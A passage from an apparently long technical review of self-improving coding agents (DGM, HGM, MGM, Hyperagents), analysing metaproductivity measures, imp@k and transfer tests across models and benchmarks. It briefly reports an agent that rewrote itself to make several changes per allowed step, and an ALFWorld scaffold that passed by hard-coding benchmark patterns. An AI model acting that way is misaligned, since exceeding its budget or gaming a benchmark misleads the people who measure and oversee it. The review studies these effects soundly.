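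The results were different when Rong He planted false rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Many failures now had the same cause, so an edit prompted by one could fix others, and the average score rose by 5.4 points. But the model did not always find the cause. Another planted rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scoring program required "5". In 12 cases the model saw a failure caused by this rule, and none of its 12 rewrites fixed the problem. In six of those cases, it attributed the failure to not having followed the rule.

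A second experiment used held-out questions, an analysis plan written in advance and an output format that the model could not change. Qwen3-4B repaired a question 20 points more often after seeing its own failure on that question than after seeing another failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a second small model, the difference was 7 points and may have been chance. However, with clean instructions, no method produced a clear gain on held-out questions, even after eight rounds of revision. When the instructions contained the planted rounding rule, Qwen3-4B gained 13 to 15 points in eight rounds under all three methods tested, each time by removing the rule.

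Another test used naturally occurring faults rather than planted bugs. An agent answered questions about a shop by writing short programs that called a library of helper functions, and it kept making the same few mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. Edits raised its held-out score by 9.8 points, but the model was told which function or instruction to change, which it would normally have to work out for itself.

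These experiments can't explain why DGM's edits lacked direction. The small models received the failed question and its answer, while DGM's coding agent received only a general proposal. The models, tasks and editable material also differed. The DGM evidence comes from a single system with one pair of models that are now old. Each agent was tested once, and most of the Polyglot children attempted only ten tasks. Current models may well make more directed edits to a coding agent.

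Still, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports a result consistent with the importance of shared faults. It compares three models as editors of the same coding agent on tasks in the Go language. The agent initially solved 18.5% of held-out tasks. It reached 34.2% when the small GPT-OSS-20B did the editing, 33.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 35.6% with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three editors suppressed the same fault, which the paper calls "self-inflicted test pollution". An editor has to be good enough to find such a fault and write a working fix, but among these three, which all managed that, a stronger model made little difference to the score.

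## Measuring the ability to improve

DGM chooses parent agents largely by how well they program, and does not separately score how well they modify agents. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that program better also have a "better ability to self-modify and self-improve", since self-modification is itself a coding task.

DGM's logs only partly support this. Later agents produced fewer broken offspring, but better agents' edits did not raise scores more than worse agents' edits did. Two later projects tried to directly measure the ability to improve. HGM rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Hyperagents gives a fixed modifying agent a set number of attempts and records the gain.

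### The best agent in a clade

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues apply the term to agents. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent $a$ is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a) = E\left[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the tree of agents so far, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that tree. $U(a')$ is the average share of tasks that $a'$ solves. The expectation is over the ways the search could go if it modifies $a$ next and then follows its usual rules, $\pi$. The maximum applies only if the search can identify the best agent at the end. Otherwise, the utility of the agent it would select replaces the maximum.

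CMP therefore depends on the search as well as the agent. The same agent has a lower CMP with three modifications left than with three hundred, and its CMP may change if the search follows different rules.

Wang and colleagues connect this measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. Their Theorem 1 concerns an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the exact CMP of any agent. Access to such an oracle is enough to implement the Gödel Machine under these conditions:

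- Only the quality of the final agent counts, with no reward along the way.
- Quality means performance on the evaluation tasks, and trials are repeatable. An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test happens or what happened before it.
- The machine has a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
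- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The theorem also simplifies the machine's choices. At each step, the machine is given only the current parent, its newest child and the remaining budget. It either accepts the child as the new parent or keeps the old one. At the end, it returns either the current parent or its newest child.

In the proof, if the machine accepts the child, all later agents descend from that child, so the agent it finally returns belongs to the child's clade. If it keeps the parent, the final agent belongs to the parent's clade. The expected quality of the final agent is therefore the CMP of whichever agent the machine chooses now. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity a Q-value, the expected final reward from taking an action and then following a given policy. A policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, calculated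 under that same policy. The Gödel Machine would use its proofs to make the same choices, including keeping the parent in a tie.

The theorem shows that CMP is the right quantity to know in this simplified setting, but not that a search guided by rough estimates of CMP comes close to optimal. An exact oracle would require knowledge of how future rewrites will turn out, which nobody has for real coding agents.

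The theorem's assumption that testing costs nothing is also far from true in practice. Fu and colleagues report that writing a new variant with the SIFT system costs about $0.12, while testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. One step also doesn't always mean one modification, since Wang and colleagues found an HGM agent that had rewritten itself to make several successive changes within one modification step.

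### Estimating CMP from test results

HGM estimates CMP from the agents that already exist. It adds up the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and takes the share of passes:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the clade of } a}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}$$

Take two agents with ten tests each:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled results | Estimate |
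|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 60 | 43% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 35 of 50 | 39 of 60 | 65% |

A is the better programmer by its own results, but B has the better family, so HGM prefers to modify B.

HGM allows for errors in its estimates by using Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is narrower when there are more tests. Early in a run, A's draw would be higher than B's less than one time in a hundred. If HGM used only the agents' own ten results, A's draw would be higher about four times in five. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

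HGM also separates testing from modification. DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, while HGM assigns one task at a time, favouring agents that have themselves done well on earlier tasks. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore produces about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, the same budget would cover only 13 agents.

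HGM uses an average to estimate CMP, which is an expected maximum. Suppose one agent has two descendants that pass 9 of 10 and 1 of 10 tests, and another has two that pass 5 of 10 each. Both pairs average 50%, but the first contains a much better agent. HGM's testing rule reduces this problem by giving more tests to strong agents. If the descendant with 9 passes takes 30 more tests and passes 27, its pair's average rises to 74%, which is still well below the maximum of 90%.

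The average has one practical advantage in that it lets a promising child rank above its parent. If agents were ranked by the best member of their clades, a child could never rank above its parent, because the parent's clade includes the child's, and so no agent could ever beat the seed. The theorem avoids this problem because its machine drops the agent it does not choose, but HGM keeps every agent available.

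The estimate also uses only past test results, while CMP concerns agents that do not exist yet. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score. HGM therefore relies on DGM's assumption for every new agent until its first descendants have some test results.

### Did the estimate predict later success?

Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's guidance score for an agent matched the later success of that agent's descendants. After each search, they took the best measured score among the descendants as the target. They excluded the agent's own score because DGM and SICA use it as their guidance score, so including it would have put the same number on both sides of the comparison.

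HGM's estimate needed a further correction because it normally includes the best descendant's results. For this test, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. Suppose B's 35 passes come from three branches, with 12 of 20, 16 of 20 and 7 of 10. If the best descendant is in the second branch, the prediction uses only the other two, giving 19 of 30, or 63%. The formula cannot cover agents with only one child, because removing that child's branch leaves no results.

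The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Guidance score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
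| HGM, pooled estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

All the correlations for DGM and SICA are positive, so an agent's own score gives some indication of how well its descendants perform, and DGM's assumption looks weak rather than false. HGM's estimate did better in every column, although its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weights.

These numbers are less comparable than they look. The correlations appear to come from each system's own search tree, so they cover different agents, and a correlation depends on how widely the agents vary. Related agents also often have the same best descendant, so the data contain fewer independent cases than agents.

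A high correlation may reflect inherited task skill rather than skill at making changes. In DGM's logs, when two parents' scores differed, their children's scores differed by about two-thirds as much. If HGM's agents inherit task skill in the same way, a good programmer will tend to have good descendants in every branch, even if it is no better than others at making changes. Pooling would then help mainly by measuring inherited task skill with more tests. Wang and colleagues count the larger sample as one of the estimate's advantages.

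Fu and colleagues criticise the quality of those tests. HGM gives agents different random tasks, so an agent can score well because its tasks happened to be easy. Running tests in parallel adds to the problem because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse, although the effect had almost disappeared after 50.

SIFT avoids this by testing every agent on the same tasks, and it uses a language-model judge as a second guide. In one Polyglot run, the judge's ranking of 50 agents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their measured accuracy when the judge saw complete files, and 0.40 when it saw only the changes. These correlations do not show whether the judge can predict the success of an agent's descendants. Fu and colleagues describe one case in which the judge preferred an agent over others with higher scores. A child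 of that agent became the best in the run, at 42%, but one case cannot show that the judge recognises good ancestors in general.

### What HGM gained from its guide

Wang and colleagues then compared the three systems as searches. All started from the same agent, used the same models and had up to 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
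| Seed agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA failed on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its requests repeatedly exceeded the model's maximum input length.

HGM solved 34 SWE-bench tasks to DGM's 32. Their Polyglot percentages fit whole numbers of tasks out of 59, which gives HGM 18 and DGM 16. Gaps this small could easily be luck. Fu and colleagues list HGM's 30.5% beside SIFT's scores on all 225 Polyglot tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 30.5%, so SIFT's narrow lead over HGM was not measured on the same tasks.

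The saving in computing time is much larger. HGM used less than half of DGM's CPU-hours on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. However, HGM also runs modifications and tests in parallel without waiting for either to finish, which Wang and colleagues expected to save time. Because HGM and DGM differ in their guide, testing rule and scheduling, the saving cannot be credited to CMP alone. SIFT also runs the two steps in parallel, and this produced most of its speed-up.

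In a larger run, HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. HGM also used these tasks to select agents, so the gain needs confirmation on other datasets and models.

The success of a clade also depends on how the system writes its edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's rule for choosing parents but changes what the modifying agent sees. HGM bases each edit on one attempt at one task. MGM can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

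HGM and MGM started from the same agent, used the same model and each had 200 tests and 24 modifications. On the Polyglot subset, the seed agent scored 50.8%, HGM's best agent 77.9% and MGM's best 93.2%. On SWE-bench, the scores in the same order were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%, and HGM's and MGM's best agents were only three tasks apart. MGM also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, so the two systems differ in more than their edits.

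The Polyglot result suggests that the same seed agent can produce much better descendants under a different editing procedure. MGM also makes credit harder to assign. If an agent improves after seeing how an unrelated agent solved a task, HGM's formula credits the improved agent's ancestors but not the unrelated agent that supplied the idea.

### A fixed modifier and a fixed number of attempts

A clade's success depends on both the quality of the starting program and the quality of the edits. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* explains why observing a single run cannot separate the two. Suppose two agents both score zero, but any modifier would raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early modifier edits the first agent and a later modifier edits the second, the later one looks far better, although the two modifiers are equally good. Comparing only agents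 with the same starting score does not solve the problem, because both of these agents start at zero.

Comparing an earlier and a later improvement procedure from the same starting point, with equal budgets, avoids the problem. Of the 26 studies the audit found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison.

The Hyperagents paper by Zhang and colleagues comes close with improvement@k (imp@k). The measure works on a meta agent $M$, which makes the changes, and a task agent $A$, which does the tasks:

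1. $M$ produces up to $k$ new task agents, starting from $A$ and continuing from any of the variants. $M$ itself stays the same throughout.
2. The researchers choose the variant with the best score on validation tasks, a separate set for making this choice.
3. They run that variant on test tasks and subtract the test score of $A$.

The appendix gives the formula

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A'\in\mathcal{A}^{(k)}}\text{Evaluate}(A') - \text{Evaluate}(A)$$

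where $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new task agents. Taken literally, the formula picks the winner on the same tasks that measure the gain, which would favour lucky agents. The separate validation set in the experiments avoids this.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether skill at making modifications carries over to a new kind of task. They first ran DGM-Hyperagents on paper review and robot rewards, the two domains from its ablations. The original DGM is poorly suited to these domains because people wrote its diagnosis prompt for coding, and its median test score was zero in both. When the researchers rewrote the prompt by hand for each domain, DGM scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. DGM-Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372 without this help, but its lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant.

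So DGM's failure outside coding came largely from a fixed prompt that did not suit the tasks. This is evidence that the fixed prompt is a bottleneck, but weaker evidence on whether agents that code well are also good at modifying agents.

### Transfer to mathematics grading

For the transfer test, Zhang and colleagues used a task that those runs had not included. An agent reads a solution to a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, along with a reference solution and a marking guide, then gives the solution one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. The training, validation and test sets had 100 tasks each.

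The researchers took one agent from each of five earlier runs, and chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it. Take an agent with score $s$ and $m$ descendants, where descendant $j$ scores $s_j$ and comes $g_j$ generations later. The agent's growth score is

$$G = \frac{0.6^{g_1}(s_1-s) + \dots + 0.6^{g_m}(s_m-s)}{m}$$

The growth score weights a child's gain at 60%, a grandchild's at 36%, and so on, similar to the shrinking weights in STOP's $u^\lambda$. Unlike HGM's estimate, it subtracts the agent's own score. An agent at 40% whose children average 70% gets a high growth score, while one at 70% whose children also average 70% gets zero. This comes closer to measuring skill at modifying agents, but it favours weak agents because their descendants have more room to improve.

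The table gives imp@50 for each starting point, as the median of five runs. The transferred DGM agents come from the customised version.

| Starting point | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, initial agent | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| DGM, transferred agent | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |
| Hyperagent, initial | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Hyperagent, only the task agent transferred | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Hyperagent, only the meta agent transferred | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
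| Hyperagent, both transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The row for the transferred meta agent alone provides the strongest evidence. Its runs started from the same task agent as the initial hyperagent's runs, so a more promising starting program cannot explain the gain. All five of its runs reached at least 0.55, while none of the initial hyperagent's runs got above 0.13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

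It is less clear what the transferred meta agents had learned. Zhang and colleagues point to two additions that appeared in earlier runs. One recorded scores across generations and showed whether they were rising. The other stored notes, including one that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while generation 64 was better balanced. A later meta agent could read these notes before making its next change. In another case, the added code detected that an agent was accepting 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction.

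### How much of the gain was formatting?

The gain of 0.63 looks larger than it is because the starting score was zero. The initial task agent did not put its answers in the required format, so even correct grades scored zero. A program that picked one of the four grades at random, in the right format, would score about 0.25. ProofAutoGrader, a grading program that people wrote around a single detailed prompt, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. Much of the gain may therefore have required only correctly formatted answers and a reasonable prompt.

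The individual results fit this explanation. Of the ten runs with an initial meta agent, nine gained less than 0.20 and one gained 0.56. All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained between 0.54 and 0.66. No run gained between 0.20 and 0.54, which suggests that there was a single large hurdle, after which the language model could already grade fairly well.

Paper review had the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the initial agent's score of zero there to an interface failure, not a lack of reviewing ability. The transferred meta agents came from runs that had to overcome this problem, so they may have retained a practice of checking the output format. That would still be useful in a new domain, but it is much narrower than a general ability to improve agents. The initial meta agent was also easy to beat, since its instruction was a single sentence telling it to modify any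 part of the codebase.

The computing budgets may have differed too. Imp@50 measures the budget in attempts, and an evolved meta agent can use more model calls in each attempt, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their iterations do not all use the same amount of computation. A meta agent that tests several ideas before submitting one would get a higher imp@50 partly by using more computation.

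### The advantage after 200 iterations

Zhang and colleagues also ran the complete system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agents free to change. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents ended at a median of 0.640, with a 95% interval of 0.550 to 0.720. Runs that started from the initial hyperagent ended at 0.610, with an interval of 0.510 to 0.680. The difference was not statistically significant.

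Given enough time, the initial hyperagent nearly caught up. The transferred skill sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence that it led to better final agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvements may accumulate across runs, though the final scores give this little support. They also point out that gains become harder as scores rise. Their runs levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they think may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed.

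Another run started from ProofAutoGrader, with a transferred meta agent, which avoided the formatting problem. After 200 iterations, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, but slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones. A gain of three or four points is probably a more realistic guide than a gain of 63 points to what these meta agents can add to a working program.

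Some hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which is normally fixed. In every run, they started with random choice and wrote rules that balanced high scores against how often an agent had already been a parent. Their average test score on papers and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

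### What each measure costs and leaves out

HGM's estimate takes almost no extra computation because it reuses test results that the search needs anyway. HGM can therefore update it after every test and use it to choose the next parent. Imp@k requires a new search for each meta agent, so it is practical for comparing a few finished agents but not for guiding a search. Based on the paper's estimates, one imp@50 run on mathematics grading uses roughly 20 to 30 million tokens (word fragments). Measuring 100 variants this way would use 2 to 3 billion tokens, while a complete 100-iteration run on papers and robot rewards used about 84 million.

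Measuring imp@k takes more computation than HGM's estimate, but it gives a cleaner comparison. When the starting agent and algorithm are the same, a difference in imp@k reflects the meta agents, apart from luck and unequal computation. A difference in HGM's estimate can also come from inherited task skill, from later agents in the clade that happen to be good modifiers, or from easy test tasks.

Imp@k keeps the meta agent fixed by design, so unlike CMP, it doesn't measure a meta agent's ability to improve itself. Suppose one meta agent writes slightly better task agents from the start, while another overtakes it after using its first twenty attempts to improve its own methods. CMP could rank the second higher if the budget were large enough, but imp@k would test only its original form. The fixed-editor ablation covers part of this gap by comparing whole runs with and without changes to the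 modifier.

Both measures still count an improvement only when a benchmark score rises. A change that makes an agent's code easier to modify adds to CMP only if some descendant scores higher before the budget runs out. In paper review, the score is agreement with past conference decisions, so a meta agent gets a high imp@k by producing agents that predict those decisions, even if those agents can't write a useful review.

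## Transfer tests: other models, benchmarks, languages and tasks

Researchers check whether a gain in benchmark score transfers by testing the finished agent under conditions that played no part in its development. The gain might depend on a scaffold that suits only one language model or one collection of tasks. Neither HGM's estimate nor imp@k measures transfer.

### Freezing the agent and changing one thing

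The researchers freeze the selected agent so that it cannot adapt further. They then change one thing, such as the language model or the benchmark, and run both the frozen agent and the seed agent under the new conditions.

The seed's score with the new model matters as much as the evolved agent's. Suppose an evolved agent scores 50% with an old model and 60% with a new one, while the seed goes from 20% to 55%. The evolved scaffold adds 30 points with the old model but only five with the new one, so the agent's higher score comes almost entirely from the better model.

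Testing a scaffold on new tasks removes from its score both the luck of selection and any fit to the old tasks. Testing it with a new model on the old tasks removes only the luck in the old model's replies, because anything the scaffold encodes about those tasks still helps. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. One scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every selection task without calling its language model, using fixed rules and a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. Its score would be the same with any model, so it would pass a model-transfer test even though it contains little beyond the benchmark's own patterns.

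Noise is a bigger problem in transfer tests than in the original runs because the gains are often smaller. A gain is the difference between two scores, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Below, a "clear" gain is one at least twice its standard error. This threshold is slightly strict because the seed and the evolved agent attempt the same tasks, which cancels some of the variation.

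### STOP's improver on five new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver on five other tasks, still with GPT-4, after four rounds of STOP had produced it on noisy parity. They had some reason to expect it to transfer, because the prompts that produced it never mentioned parity.

One new task was the same puzzle with no wrong labels. Another, String Grid Distance, came from a programming competition. In 3-SAT, a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. In maxcut, it splits a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In quadratic assignment, it places facilities at locations as cheaply as possible, and the modified version also gives each facility preferences among the locations.

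| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String Grid Distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | +12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | +1.5 |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | +53.9 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | +15.5 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | +22.4 |

The evolved improver did better on all five tasks. The published table has no margins of error, so the gain on quadratic assignment could be noise, but the gain on 3-SAT is far too large to be noise. At least some of what made the improver better was evidently not specific to parity.

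All five results come from a single improver, which Zelikman and colleagues describe as a "better-performing" one from their parity runs. Because they chose it by its parity score, the table shows what a good run of STOP can produce and gives little evidence about an average run. The choice does not inflate the improver's scores on other tasks.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra attempts. The seed makes a single batch of requests, so the evolved improver may have gained just by using more of its allowance to try more often. On noisy parity, a plain greedy loop that used the whole allowance beat the seed by about three points. The transfer table has no such baseline, and repeated attempts might help much more on 3-SAT than on parity.

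### DGM's agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested DGM's best agents with models that had not run them during the search. They used 200 tasks for the SWE-bench agent and all 225 for the Polyglot agent. The table includes the original models for comparison.

| Agent evolved on | Model running it | Seed | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the original | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
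| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, the original | 14.2% | 30.7% | +16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | +1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | +1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that DGM's improvements generalise beyond the model used in the run. The SWE-bench agent's results support this. Its gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nine times the standard error of about 4.4 points. Its gain with o3-mini is 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is only a third of the original gain.

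The Polyglot agent's results do not support the conclusion. Its gains with the two Claude models are about three tasks each out of 225, or 0.3 standard errors. Two runs of one unchanged agent would often differ by more. The typical difference would be about three percentage points, or seven tasks, based on the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in other agents.

The measured gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was small, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +10 points, so a useful improvement is still possible. The original gain with o3-mini was 15 points larger, and that difference is 2.6 times its standard error. Much of DGM's improvement on Polyglot therefore seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

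### How much did the seed's weak tools matter?

With the seed agent, all three models solved between 19% and 23% of the SWE-bench tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than its predecessor. When models of different ability get similar scores, something else is probably limiting them, and the seed's whole-file editor is an obvious candidate. With the evolved scaffold, the same models' scores differed more, at 33.0%, 50.0% and 59.5%.

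On Polyglot, most solutions are a single short file, so overwriting the whole file does little harm. The Claude models already solved 32% and 36% of the tasks with the seed, so there was less for a better editor to fix. The evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the seed. The Polyglot search may have fixed a problem that o3-mini had with the seed but Claude did not.

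This explanation would account for most of the pattern, though no one has tested it directly. One test would be to add only a line editor to the seed and run it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score near 59.5% would mean that the editor produced almost the whole transferred gain, while one near 30% would mean that the other changes mattered more. The evolved agent also makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one, which would help with most models but costs more to run.

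Repairing a bad tool is a real improvement that many models can use, but any competent engineer would have made the same repair. The 40.5-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much an evolved scaffold would help an agent that already had good tools.

### From one benchmark to another

Zhang and colleagues also ran each of DGM's best agents on the benchmark that the other had evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 65 Polyglot tasks (28.9%), compared with the seed's 32 (14.2%), a gain of 3.9 standard errors. It had not been exposed to Polyglot as it evolved, yet it did almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which solved 69. This is the DGM paper's best evidence of general improvement.

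The seed scores suggest that this test changed the model as well as the benchmark. On Polyglot, the seed scored 14.2% with o3-mini but 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that ran the agents during the SWE-bench search. The scaffold therefore appears to have transferred to a new model and a new benchmark at once. The large gain also appears to have been measured with the one model that did badly with the seed on Polyglot. The test doesn't show whether the SWE-bench agent would help Claude on Polyglot.

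In the other direction, the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the seed's 20.0%. It solved nine more of the 200 tasks, a difference of only 1.1 standard errors. Zhang and colleagues cite the gains in both directions as evidence that DGM acquired general skills, but only the gain from SWE-bench to Polyglot is clear. The asymmetry makes sense, because tools for large projects should also work on short exercises, while a search on short exercises gives an agent little reason to develop such tools.

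### From one language to another

In a separate run, DGM used only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than the agent from the run on all six languages. On the other five languages, which were not used in the search, it was somewhat worse than that agent but still at a similar level, and well above both the seed and Aider. Most of its improvements were evidently not specific to Python.

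*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* went further and evolved a separate scaffold for each language, then moved it unchanged to the others. The scaffolds helped in 18 of 20 scaffold-language combinations. If each combination were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The combinations aren't independent, since they share scaffolds and languages, but the result would still be hard to explain by luck alone.

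The scaffolds had similar general habits but used different commands, test locations and project layouts. Between 20% and 40% of each scaffold was specific to its language's tools. A version reduced to the general habits matched scaffolds evolved for the target language in some cases but not others, so the language-specific part sometimes helped too.

### HGM on SWE-bench Lite

Wang and colleagues took the best agent from HGM's 8,000-test run and tested it on SWE-bench Lite. Of Lite's 300 tasks, 207 do not appear in SWE-bench Verified, which the run had used for selection.

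| Agent and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| HGM's best, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's best, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

HGM's agent solved 83 of the unseen tasks and the seed agent solved 72, a gain of 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that HGM improves general coding ability without overfitting to Verified. The gain is about two-thirds of the 8.2 points gained on Verified, which fits their view. But the standard error is 4.8 points, so the data are also consistent with no transfer or complete transfer.

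SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold, solved 82 of the unseen tasks with GPT-5 mini, one fewer than HGM's agent. This result supports the claim that HGM's agent matched a good human design, but not that it surpassed one.

The GPT-5 result is harder to interpret because there is no seed score with the same model. HGM's agent solved 18 more of the unseen tasks with GPT-5 than with GPT-5 mini, but a stronger model would probably have helped the seed too. Wang and colleagues compare the GPT-5 result with SWE-agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, which differs in both scaffold and model. HGM's agent solved 101 tasks and SWE-agent solved 100, which shows that HGM's scaffold works well with GPT-5 but not how much the self-modifications contributed to its score.

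A test on SWE-bench-Live, a collection of more recent tasks, also lacks a comparison with the seed. HGM's agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex mini, solved 27.0% of the Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous best entry on the leaderboard. Newer tasks reduce the risk that the model saw the answers in training, but a leaderboard position doesn't show how much the agent improved on its seed.

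### The Mendel Gödel Machine and HGM compared

Liu and colleagues test both MGM and HGM, and report seed scores for most of the tests. For the benchmark test, both systems evolved agents on Polyglot with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers then ran those agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger projects, and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

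HGM's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot. It solved 8 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, where the seed solved 10, and 26 on Multilingual, where the seed solved 25. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to be meaningful, but a 27-point gain should have been visible on either benchmark if it had carried over. MGM's agent solved 16 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and 33 on Multilingual, 6 and 8 more than the seed. Neither gain is clear by itself, at 1.3 and 1.5 standard errors, but the combined gain of 14 tasks out of 120 is almost exactly two standard errors.

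To test transfer to other models, the researchers took agents that had evolved on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same Qwen model and ran them on those tasks with two DeepSeek models.

| Model | Seed | HGM's agent | MGM's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

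Both agents gained more with the new models than with the one they had evolved on, just as DGM's agent did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The seed scores may again explain why. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with the seed than the smaller Flash did, which suggests a poor fit between seed and model. *SelfSearch* also started from an agent based on DGM's seed, and that agent scored 81.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks and limits were different, but a gap of more than 30 points makes it unlikely that the model itself limited the seed's score here. Both evolved scaffolds may have fixed an incompatibility that hardly affected Qwen.

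Liu and colleagues also ran MGM's Polyglot agent on the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it solved 96.9% of the tasks. They see this as further evidence that the improvements are reusable. Without the seed agent's score with that model, the result could be due as much to the model as to the scaffold. They acknowledge that small task subsets and few runs leave uncertainty about all their results.

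### Swapping models in other systems

*SelfSearch* uses no benchmark scores during its search, so every benchmark task is held out. Yang and colleagues moved two final agents from a GPT search to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where they scored 83.3% and 85.0%, compared with 81.7% for the seed. They also moved two agents from a DeepSeek search to GPT-5.6 Luna, where they scored 79.2% and 76.7%, compared with 75.0% for the seed. All four agents beat the seed, but only by two to five tasks out of 120, and no gain reached one standard error.

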